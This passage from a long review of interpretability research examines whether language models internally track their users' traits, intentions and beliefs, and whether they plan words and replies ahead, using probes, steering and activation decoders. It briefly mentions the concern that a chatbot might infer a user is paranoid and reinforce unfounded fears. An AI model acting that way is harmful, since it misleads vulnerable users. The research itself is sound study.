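| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Every reading probe scored within the uncertainty around its floor, and every control probe scored below the floor. The values of *U* mean little here because the headroom they are divided by is almost zero. For age, the floor and the probe's score both round to 0.98, and the *U* of 0.11 comes from a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point. If the probe had scored one percentage point higher, *U* would have been about 0.55.

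The cues were in the users' own messages, which predicted the traits as well as the full conversations did. Some of these cues were specific to the model playing the user. When Garg trained the wording classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. Running the same test on the dashboard's probes would be useful. If they lost much less accuracy than the wording classifier, they would be detecting something more general than the way one model writes when playing a teenager.

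These results don't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model. The role-players wrote their messages to reveal the trait, so a model with a detailed picture of the user and one that only registers typical vocabulary would both produce probe scores near 0.98. Conversations with no hints wouldn't help either, because no probe could do better than guessing. A good test needs a trait that a reader can infer but a classifier that only counts words can't. The same reanalysis found such a case in earlier work on truth. A wording classifier trained on comparisons of numbers judged Spanish–English translations no better than chance, while the published probes got 97% right.

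The steering results show that the model's later layers respond to the directions the probes found, which the accuracy scores can't show. But the probes learned these directions from role-played conversations, where each trait came with its own vocabulary. Adding the direction for a wealthy user may therefore have much the same effect as adding a few expensive-sounding words to the prompt. To show that the model uses the direction in a normal conversation, researchers would also have to remove it and find that the answers to rich and poor users become more alike.

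A forum post, *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, describes how such a reading changes when a new user takes over the conversation. In conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, age probes switched to the new user immediately if the first user had said they were leaving, and usually within one or two turns otherwise. The reading evidently follows recent evidence and isn't fixed at the start. But a word counter that used only the latest messages might switch just as quickly.

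### What the user wants but doesn't say

A user's traits are hard to separate from the user's wording because traits affect so much of what a person writes. Intentions are easier to test, since two people can send the same message for different reasons.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, uses messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. Each message has two versions that end with the same sentences. The sentence before these expresses pride and invites no criticism in one version, and asks for blunt feedback in the other. A probe reads the hidden state just before the reply. Kwon worded each intention in eight ways, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, so that it couldn't rely on familiar phrases.

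In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the probe's accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24, while a word-count classifier scored 48%. The same probe reached 99% on versions of two models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so these versions must have learned the distinction from ordinary text.

In that test the user states the intention outright. In a harder version, the user only implies it through context, for example by saying that the object is a birthday present for their mother (which suggests they want appreciation) or that it is going into a portfolio (which suggests they want criticism). Kwon also tested the contrast between users who want someone to listen to a difficulty and users who want help solving it. The last column shows the values Garg's formula gives for these results, with the ceiling again set to 1.

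| Intention | Word counts | Probe | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation or criticism, stated | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Appreciation or criticism, implied | 0.65 | 0.87–0.95 | 0.63–0.86 |
| Being heard or getting help, implied | 0.57 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.33–0.67 |

These results leave far more room for improvement than the dashboard study did, and the probes achieve a good part of it. A probe might detect only the warm tone of a message about a birthday present, so Kwon trained one on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. Its accuracy was 83% in one model and 63% in another, so tone explains some of the original result, at least in the second model.

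The word-counting baseline is also weak. It can't connect "be blunt" with a differently worded request for criticism, but a modern text classifier might. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used stronger baselines on a related question, what a request requires the model to do. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified the property being tested in 79% of cases. The text baselines, which included a model that converts whole sentences into vectors representing their meaning, identified it in about 62%. This makes it less likely that probes for intention only reflect vocabulary, although the paper tested what a request requires rather than the user's reason for making it.

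Models didn't always act on the user's intention, even when the probe found it. When users wanted appreciation, three of Kwon's six models avoided giving unrequested feedback only 57% to 65% of the time. The other three did so 82% to 93% of the time, although the probe was equally accurate in all six. Steering raised the three lower rates to between 85% and 98%.

This is weak evidence that the models understood the user's intention and then ignored it, because the steering made them more appreciative whatever the user wanted. It even suppressed criticism that users had asked for. The share of replies offering feedback to those users fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in another, and from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B. Kwon replies that the steering direction is almost unrelated to the one that best separates replies with feedback from replies without it. This makes it less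 likely that the steering simply turns feedback off, but it doesn't explain why the models gave less feedback even when users explicitly asked for it.

When users wanted to be heard, steering failed a basic control because random directions of the same size changed the amount of advice as much as the learned direction did. The evidence that models represent implied intentions is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how they use those representations.

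In the appreciation test with the small Qwen model, a plain instruction worked about as well as steering, raising the share of replies without unwanted feedback from 65% to 93%. Telling the model only to consider what the person was looking for lowered that share to 45%. Kwon suggests that the model interpreted this instruction as permission to help.

### What a user believes, several turns later

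A good answer also depends on what the user believes, for instance that honey goes bad. A blog post, *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), tested whether probes can still read such a belief after the conversation has moved on. GPT-5-mini played users who believed a claim, rejected it or weren't sure. After three to six turns on other topics, the user returned to the claim with a neutral question. The study used 121 claims and tested the probes on ones that weren't in their training data.

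At the end of that question, a probe on Qwen3-8B identified the user's belief with 81.7% accuracy, against 57.9% for a word-based classifier. But the word-based classifier scored 86.4% on the user's opening message, where the user had first revealed the belief, so a reader who remembered only that message could have done better than the probe. The probe shows that the model still has access to the belief many turns later, but not that it has inferred anything the wording didn't reveal.

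The researcher also tested how information about the user's belief reaches the last position. When that position was blocked from attending to the opening message, the belief probe's accuracy fell to between 38% and 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. A probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80%. Unlike the block in Dokme and Heck's booking experiment, this one affected only the last position. The words in between could still attend to the opening message, and the last position could still attend to those words, but hardly any of the belief came through in a form the probe could use. The model seems to have retrieved the user's belief from the opening message when the topic returned.

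In the post, steering the model along this direction had no reliable effect. The direction that separated believers from doubters differed for almost every claim, so there may be no general "the user believes this" direction to steer along.

### Describing the user in words

A probe can only detect traits that researchers have thought to label. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the AI lab Transluce trained decoders to extract a model's assumptions about its user from its activations. They were concerned that a chatbot might, for instance, infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears. The decoders recovered these assumptions better than asking the model directly, and they predicted how the model would behave after targeted changes to its internal activity. The second result is more important, because a decoder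 that had only learned to guess plausible facts about users would have no obvious way to predict the effects of such changes.

Decoders of this type learn from questions with known answers, which encourages guessing. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) limit guessing by compressing the activations before passing them to the decoder. They train the system to predict the model's behaviour from the compressed activations.

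Natural language autoencoders need no labelled answers once they are past an initial training stage. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives a single hidden state *h*, without the transcript, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second copy receives only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the hidden state. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which the researchers measure as

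$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions captured much but not all of what was in the hidden states.

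The descriptions often mentioned user traits that could be inferred from the context, such as gender or occupation. The researchers checked the descriptions on texts where they knew the answers, and found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They point out that a language model given the full text would probably do well on these tests too. The tests therefore show that the method can recover such traits from one hidden state, but not that the hidden state reveals more about the user than the text does.

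During testing, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, descriptions of its hidden states suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The user's message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the right language before the switch and almost never mentioned any other foreign language.

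Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then guessed that the model had trained on foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated the user's message into English but not the reply. They searched the training data and found examples. Because the description led them to a real fault in the data, it is unlikely to be pure invention. It's less clear that the model had formed a belief about the user. The count across the five conversations measured references to the language, which a model could also produce if it were only preparing to write in Russian.

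The method also lets researchers test a description by editing it. In a toy example, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's own hidden states. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. An equivalent test for the language case would change "Russian speaker" to "English speaker" and check whether the model replied in English.

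The main weakness of natural language autoencoders is that they make things up. A description of a hidden state from a text about Korean history might name a king whom the text never mentions. Statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could measure reliability only for statements about the text, which they could check against the original, and not for statements about what the model assumes. The initial training makes the problem worse, because the first copy begins by imitating another Claude model's account of what a language model would be thinking about at that point in a text. It therefore learns from the start to write plausible descriptions, and a guess about the user is often plausible.

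### Writing the user's state down

Some developers build systems that explicitly estimate the user's state, rather than relying on the model to infer it by itself. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes PUMA, which keeps such an estimate during the conversation. In the paper's example, a user says they have been taking a new medication for two weeks. The user might be worried about side effects, pleased with their progress or thinking of stopping, and each would call for a different reply.

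PUMA begins each turn with a prediction $\tilde p(s_t)$ of the user's state, based on its previous estimate and its own last action. It then chooses a new estimate *q* that stays close to the prediction but also explains the user's latest message $o_t$:

$$q(s_t)=\arg\min_q\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s_t)\,\Vert\,\tilde p(s_t)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(o_t\mid s_t)\big]\Big]$$

The first term measures how far the new estimate departs from the prediction, and the second rewards states that make the message likely. If *q* can take any form, the solution is proportional to $\tilde p(s_t)\,p(o_t\mid s_t)$. This is the Bayesian update that the older telephone systems used, applied to a state of mind instead of a restaurant booking.

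The system then compares possible actions by how much they would reduce its uncertainty about the user and how likely they are to lead to the preferred outcome. If it still rates the patient as equally likely to be anxious or thinking of stopping, a question may score better than reassurance. Luo and colleagues report that the system achieved better long-term outcomes than several systems based on language models in health counselling and motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change.

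As in the older systems, the reply depends on the estimate by design, and a developer can read and correct the estimate. But someone has to decide in advance which aspects of a user the system should track, and most conversations don't come with the labels for user states that the health datasets had.

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an explicit user state only to create training data. A simulator gives an artificial user goals, concerns and moods, and updates them at every turn. One language model writes the user's messages from this state. Another, the Oracle, sees the same state and writes the assistant's replies. A student model then learns to produce the Oracle's replies from the conversation alone.

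In the ideal case, the student learns a weighted mixture of those replies. For a visible conversation *x*, a hidden state *s* and a reply *y*,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\sum_s q(s\mid x)\,q(y\mid x,s)$$

If 70% of the simulated users who wrote a given conversation about medication were anxious, 70% of the student's replies to it would be the kind that suits an anxious user. The training doesn't require the student to represent anxiety internally, as long as its replies have the right distribution.

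This training made replies much better suited to the user. On PrefEval, which tests whether a reply respects preferences the user expressed earlier, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 23.4% to 56.8%. GPT-5-mini, a strong general model, scored 90.8% without this training.

The training data also included questions and answers about the simulated users. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on each part alone to separate their effects. The table compares its PrefEval scores for replies with its scores on multiple-choice questions from PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark of preferences that users imply but don't state.

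| Training data | Correct choices about the user | Replies that follow preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 24.5% |
| Dialogues only | 24.8% | 66.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 38.6% | 22.7% |
| Both | 37.5% | 65.4% |

Training on dialogue greatly improved the model's replies but barely improved its answers to multiple-choice questions about users. Training on the questions did the reverse. Part of the gain on questions may come from practice with the four-option format, and the two columns use different benchmarks. Even so, a model can evidently get better at replying to users without getting much better at answering questions about them.

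Wang and colleagues trained three models on the full data, and all three became better at following preferences. The effect on reasoning about other people's minds was less consistent. Qwen and Llama became better at predicting what characters in short stories would believe and do. OLMo's preference score rose by 26.6 percentage points, but its scores on those two tasks fell by 8.2 and 7.0 points.

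## Choosing a word before writing it

A user's wishes and beliefs come from outside the network, but the network computes its own replies. If its hidden states contain any information about where a dialogue is going, information about the next few words of its reply is the easiest to find. Training doesn't directly reward the network for having this information, because its score at each position in a training text depends only on the probability it gave to the next token. Still, there are two theoretical reasons to expect its hidden states to contain information about later tokens.

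### How next-token training reaches further ahead

The first reason comes from the theory of prediction. In one example, a source endlessly outputs a 0, a 1 and then a random bit, and someone starts watching at an unknown point. If they see "01", they can work out that the next bit will be random and the one after it will be 0. If they see "10", they can't tell which of the two bits was random, so the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after it has a 75% chance of being 1. A predictor that treated the two cases alike would predict the next bit just as well, but the one after it less well.

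Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use this source in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* to explain what an ideal predictor has to track. The predictor tracks a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the points in the cycle where the source might be. It updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after each new token, as the older telephone systems did after each user message.

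This argument applies most directly to a system that passes a single summary from each step to the next. A transformer, the design behind current language models, could in principle process the whole text again at every position and compute the belief state only when the next token depends on it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether it represents "01" and "10" differently before that point.

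Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sources whose ideal belief states they could calculate. One source produced two random bits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. This source has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. After fitting a linear regression from hidden states to belief states, they found that distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the ideal belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less closely (0.31).

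The regression needed the hidden states from all layers together, because the last layer alone didn't contain the full set of distinctions. That makes sense, since the last layer only has to produce the next token. These networks were tiny, though, and nobody can list the hidden states behind a real conversation.

The second reason comes from how training adjusts a network. Later positions draw on the keys and values of earlier ones, so a bad prediction at token 50 also changes how the network processes token 10. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the total adjustment as

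$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position *j*, and $\theta_i$ is the network's weights as it uses them at position *i*. The terms with *j* = *i* train each position to predict its own next token. The terms with *j* > *i* train each position to be useful to later ones, even if that makes its own prediction slightly worse.

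### Deliberate preparation or useful leftovers

Finding a later word in an earlier hidden state with a probe doesn't show why the word is represented there. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something that doesn't help at the current position but will help later. In the breadcrumbs explanation, it computes only what helps with the current token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

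To separate the two, the researchers trained "myopic" networks, leaving out the terms with *j* > *i* so that training did not reward preparing for later positions. If a myopic network predicts text as well as a normally trained one, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the performance.

The first experiment used a task that required preparation. At each position, a two-layer network received a random number *x*. Usually it only had to repeat that number, but occasionally it had to output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it helps to compute each sine when its number arrives. In the hardest version, the network needed the sum only 1% of the time, and about 90% of the sines were never used. The normally trained network still computed them in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network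 and 1.26 for a program that always answers zero.

Myopic training made GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting ordinary English, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The loss in performance grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, the size of the larger Pythia model tested. That was a small model even in 2024, so the result is better evidence of the trend than of how today's chatbots work.

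### A rhyme at the line break

The best-known evidence that a model chooses a word early came from Anthropic a year later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a last word that rhymed and made sense.

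They replaced part of the model with a more readable network of 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit". Several of the important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

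The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model. The model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed too. The "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal in the original line. With those features suppressed, the model no longer made the comparison.

They also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break, so later positions apparently retrieved the choice from there through attention. The booking experiments showed a similar dependence on one place in the text, but the user had written the restaurant's price range there, whereas nobody had written "rabbit".

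In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced a line about a meadow, and injecting "rabbit" produced one about a lone white rabbit. This shows that the model can write towards a word that someone else has chosen. Suppressing "rabbit" gives better evidence of what the model does unaided, because in that case the researchers removed a candidate the model had produced itself.

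Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or the replacement network may have missed the relevant features. The researchers also chose their examples from cases where the method worked well. They estimate that it gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### What should count as planning?

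A probe can often predict a later word without any planning by the model. If a model only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its future outputs are easy to predict from almost anything. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore define latent planning by what a hidden representation of a word or concept causes. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to write that word or concept at least two tokens later.
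- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit.

A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would meet the first condition but not the second, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was called.

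The main test uses English articles. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The cases with "an" are the informative ones, because most nouns take "a" and a model that always writes "a" will usually be right.

Hanna and Ameisen traced the computation at the word "is" in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The description of the job activates features for "accountant", which then activate features that promote the word itself and others that promote "an" over "a". When the researchers set the "accountant" features to zero, the model chose "an" less often. In cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a", it chose "an" much more often after they made the planning features five times as strong, but boosting random features didn't help.

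The planned word seems to affect the article through the intermediate features. When the researchers boosted the planning features while freezing all the others, leaving only the direct effect on the output, the intervention hurt as often as it helped. If the effect came from the direction for "accountant" resembling the direction for "an", strengthening one would still have raised the score of the other.

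The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, so that "an" is just its beginning. Hanna and Ameisen reply with a second task, in which four of five dogs leave and the model has to write "is" before "1". A model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog" as a single unit.

This example also shows that the two sets of definitions divide cases differently. At the word "is", a representation of "accountant" helps predict the next token, so Wu and colleagues would class it as a breadcrumb. Hanna and Ameisen would call it planning, because the later noun determines the earlier article. Evidence against pre-caching therefore doesn't rule out every kind of planning. The "rabbit" features at the line break look more like pre-caching, because they do little to help predict the next word, "His".

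### Larger models plan more, but rarely far

Hanna and Ameisen ran the article test on five sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

| Model size | Writes "an" when the noun needs it | Features for the coming noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model | Active when the article is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
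| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Many active whether the article is right or wrong |

The smaller models sometimes failed even when they had found the later word. On the counting task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs remained but still produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog". The last row of the table suggests that the largest model had a similar problem. When it made a mistake, it usually did represent the noun, so the error must have come from how it used that information.

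Couplets require the model to look further ahead, and the results there were much weaker. In a test on 985 first lines, the 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme about 60% of the time. In one example, it followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with a line ending in "where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan when it began that second line. Partway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the "-ayed" sound.

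As in the booking and box-swapping experiments, the model looks the information up only when it needs it. For rhymes this works quite well, because many words share a sound and the model can often fit one in at the last moment.

To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme changed too, but they didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and had the steered model finish the line again, it was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones.

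The researchers did find hints of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they added such features to a model writing simple stories, it sometimes produced the whole phrase, and larger models did so more often.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning develops late because it is hard to learn and training does little to encourage it. If a model fails to predict "an" during training, the text still supplies "an" before the model predicts "accountant", so the first mistake doesn't affect the second prediction. A model that learns from its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, has to continue from its bad choices. That might encourage more planning, but Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this.

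### Do small models plan their rhymes?

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about small models. They tested 23 open models from four families and argue that models with as few as one billion parameters plan. Their method is simpler. They averaged a model's hidden states over 85 lines that rhyme with one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference to the hidden state at a single token near the end of the first line.

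Steering changed the rhyme in almost every model, about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In one example, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in the second line prepare for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete what was left. Even without a first line to rhyme with, every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. A shared subject could explain part of this, since a second line about darkness often follows a first line about the night, and it may well end in "night" or "light" without any plan. They also define a steered version of the test,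 which is more informative because it changes the target rhyme but keeps the first line the same.

I think the place where the steering happens explains more of the disagreement than the size of the models.

Steering worked most consistently at the last word of the first line, where the hidden state contains the sound that the second line has to match. Changing that state may be much like replacing the word itself. A model with no plan could then write most of the second line before using the new sound to choose the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen also steered at the end of the first line, so their evidence for forward planning has the same weakness. The "rabbit" result is stronger evidence of planning because "rabbit" is a specific word that doesn't appear in the first line.

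The two studies also set different standards for backward planning. Maar and colleagues check whether the words before the rhyme lead to it more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard by checking whether the steered words suit the new rhyme better than the original words do.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested whether models use the rhyme information that a probe can read, in three of the same families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. A linear probe could read the coming rhyme at the line boundary, and more clearly in larger models. But when they copied hidden states from one run into another, they found that only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 relied on the rhyme information at that position.

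### Words a model is ready to say

Anthropic returned to the question in July 2026 with a method that doesn't need rhymes or labelled examples. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to. They measure how a small change to a hidden state at layer ℓ and position *t* affects the final layer at that position and every later one, and average the effect over a thousand texts:

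$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's usual output step to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score for "orange" means that, on average over many contexts, such a hidden state makes the model more likely to write "orange" now or later.

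They used the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it completed a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". They then swapped the parts of the hidden states that corresponded to "fight" and "light", leaving the rest unchanged, and the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". Swapping the planned word changed both the last word and the one before it, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. However, a single couplet doesn't show how often Claude plans this way.

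The lens also shows concepts the model isn't planning to write, so seeing a word there is not enough to predict that the model will write it. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens partway through the word "crookedly". When the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across fifty similar questions, such replacements produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time.

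In a test closer to ordinary conversation, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol and the pain is gone. While the model was still reading that sentence, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safe". Before the same model was trained as an assistant, the lens showed only words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses. Assistant training had apparently taught the model to start assessing the situation before its own turn.

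In another test, researchers asked the model to think of something, such as an animal, without revealing it yet. In the seven such prompts, the item the model later named typically ranked at or near the top of the lens's output while the model was still reading the request. The researchers didn't change the item at that point in this test, so it isn't clear whether the early choice determined the later answer.

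This readable part of the model's activity holds only a limited amount. At a typical position, about 25 of the lens's directions are active, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the hidden states. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time, even counting across layers. The lens also shows only single tokens, not how they relate. "User", "refund" and "refuse" could mean that the model will refuse a refund or that it expects the user to refuse one.

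A plan might also not appear in the lens at all. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the words of the accompanying question or instruction. The model then named a French author when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Well-practised behaviour can evidently bypass this part of the network, and following the usual course of a customer-service call may be one such behaviour.

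### Why a planned word isn't a planned conversation

A couplet heavily constrains the word a model has to plan. The word must come at the end of the second line, perhaps eight words away, and rhyme with the end of the first. A conversation about a holiday or a divorce places no comparable constraint on a word five turns later.

A model that has chosen the word "fight" in advance writes every word leading up to it. In a dialogue, the user also writes part of the text. For example, a model that intends to recommend a particular hotel may first ask about the budget, and the answer may rule the hotel out. A plan for a conversation would have to include different continuations for different replies, or at least still work after a reply the model didn't expect.

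A model can seem purposeful without planning the dialogue ahead. A booking assistant that asks for the day, then the number of guests and then a name could have planned all three questions at the start, but it could also choose each one from what is still missing in the transcript. Gurnee and colleagues point out that attention lets a model retrieve earlier internal states when it needs them, so it doesn't have to keep information active from one token to the next.

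The architecture allows a plan to last, because later turns can use the keys and values computed from the hidden states in which the model chose an animal. To test whether they do, researchers could have the model choose an animal silently and then answer a user's yes-or-no questions over several turns. If they replaced the representation of "dog" with that of "eagle" when the model made its choice, and the model later said that its animal could fly, the choice would have shaped the conversation without appearing in the text. If the answers stayed the same, or fitted no single animal, the model would probably have been deciding as it answered.

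## How much of an answer or story can be read in advance?

A chatbot's reply can run to hundreds of words, so a plan for it would have to extend much further ahead than a plan for a rhyme. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a reply a probe can predict from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

The researchers chose six properties that the first word of a reply doesn't reveal. Two describe the reply's form: the number of tokens, and the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem. Two describe its content: which animal the model will put in a story, and which option it will pick in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasons. The other two are whether the model will answer hard exam questions correctly and whether it will be right to support or doubt factual claims.

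Dong and colleagues applied the probes, which were small neural networks, to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and to their base versions, which had not been trained as assistants. The probes worked best on length and number of steps in the chat models, where their predictions correlated strongly with the true values. The correlation was weaker in the base models. On the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing in both kinds of model. Accuracy fell, but not drastically, when the researchers trained a probe on one set of prompts and tested it on another.

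To enlarge the dataset, the researchers took hidden states from the prompt and also from replies cut off a few tokens before the word that revealed the animal. Some of the scores may therefore depend on having most of the sentence already written.

Dong and colleagues also tracked the probes' accuracy through the reply for the choice of animal and the correctness of exam answers. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an overall plan, then a stretch of word-by-word writing, then growing clarity as the key word approaches. But even during the dip, the model might still be able to retrieve an animal it had chosen at the start, as the booking models did with values that a probe couldn't find.

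The probes also predicted length far better than the models did. When the researchers asked chat models to estimate the length of an answer before giving it, the estimates were only slightly related to the real lengths. The base models' estimates were hardly related at all. Dong and colleagues see a gap between what a model represents and what it can report. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they had learned from many replies of known length, while the models had a few examples or none. The researchers also compared each estimate with a reply from a separate run without a request for an estimate.

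### What the prompt already gives away

Dong and colleagues compared their classification probes only with random guessing, so the results don't show how much a reader could have predicted from the prompt, which is probably quite a lot. For example, a question about why oceans matter will get a longer answer than a request for a synonym. In the multiple-choice task, the options are part of the prompt and models often choose the right one, so a text classifier that can answer the question can also predict the model's choice.

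*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) made a better comparison for length. In models of about the same size, a linear probe predicted length better than statistical baselines or a single prediction made at the end of the prompt. The probe's estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average at the word "Wait", which often means that a model is about to reconsider, compared with a drop of 0.7 elsewhere. A reader would also expect a longer answer after "Wait". But steering Llama-3.1-8B along the probe's direction made its answers to school maths problems longer or shorter, so the direction affects length as well as predicting it.

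Correctness is harder to separate from the prompt, because some questions are more difficult than others. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best text baseline, but by 7.4 points when predicting whether a model would refuse a question or make up an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers several times. Features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did, but the hidden states still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which the question's difficulty can't explain.

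The length of an answer can be predictable far ahead even when the model has no plan. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, gave models a list of digits and asked whether a certain digit occurs an odd or even number of times. The model checks one digit at a time, so doubling the list roughly doubles the reasoning. A probe could predict the length of this reasoning from its first few tokens, but the length of the list already implies it. A model that planned no further than the next digit would produce the same result.

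Xu and colleagues also used a task without this shortcut. The model reads a list of connections between points and decides whether two of the points lie on the same loop. The amount of reasoning depends on how far apart the two points are, which isn't obvious from the prompt. The probes couldn't reliably predict this amount.

### When the answer to a problem becomes readable

The digit task also shows how late an answer can appear. Xu and colleagues trained probes to read the final answer at every point in the reasoning of two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on their twelve tasks. In the smaller model, the probe gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5, no better than chance, until only one digit remained. Once the model had counted that digit, the probability jumped to 0.97.

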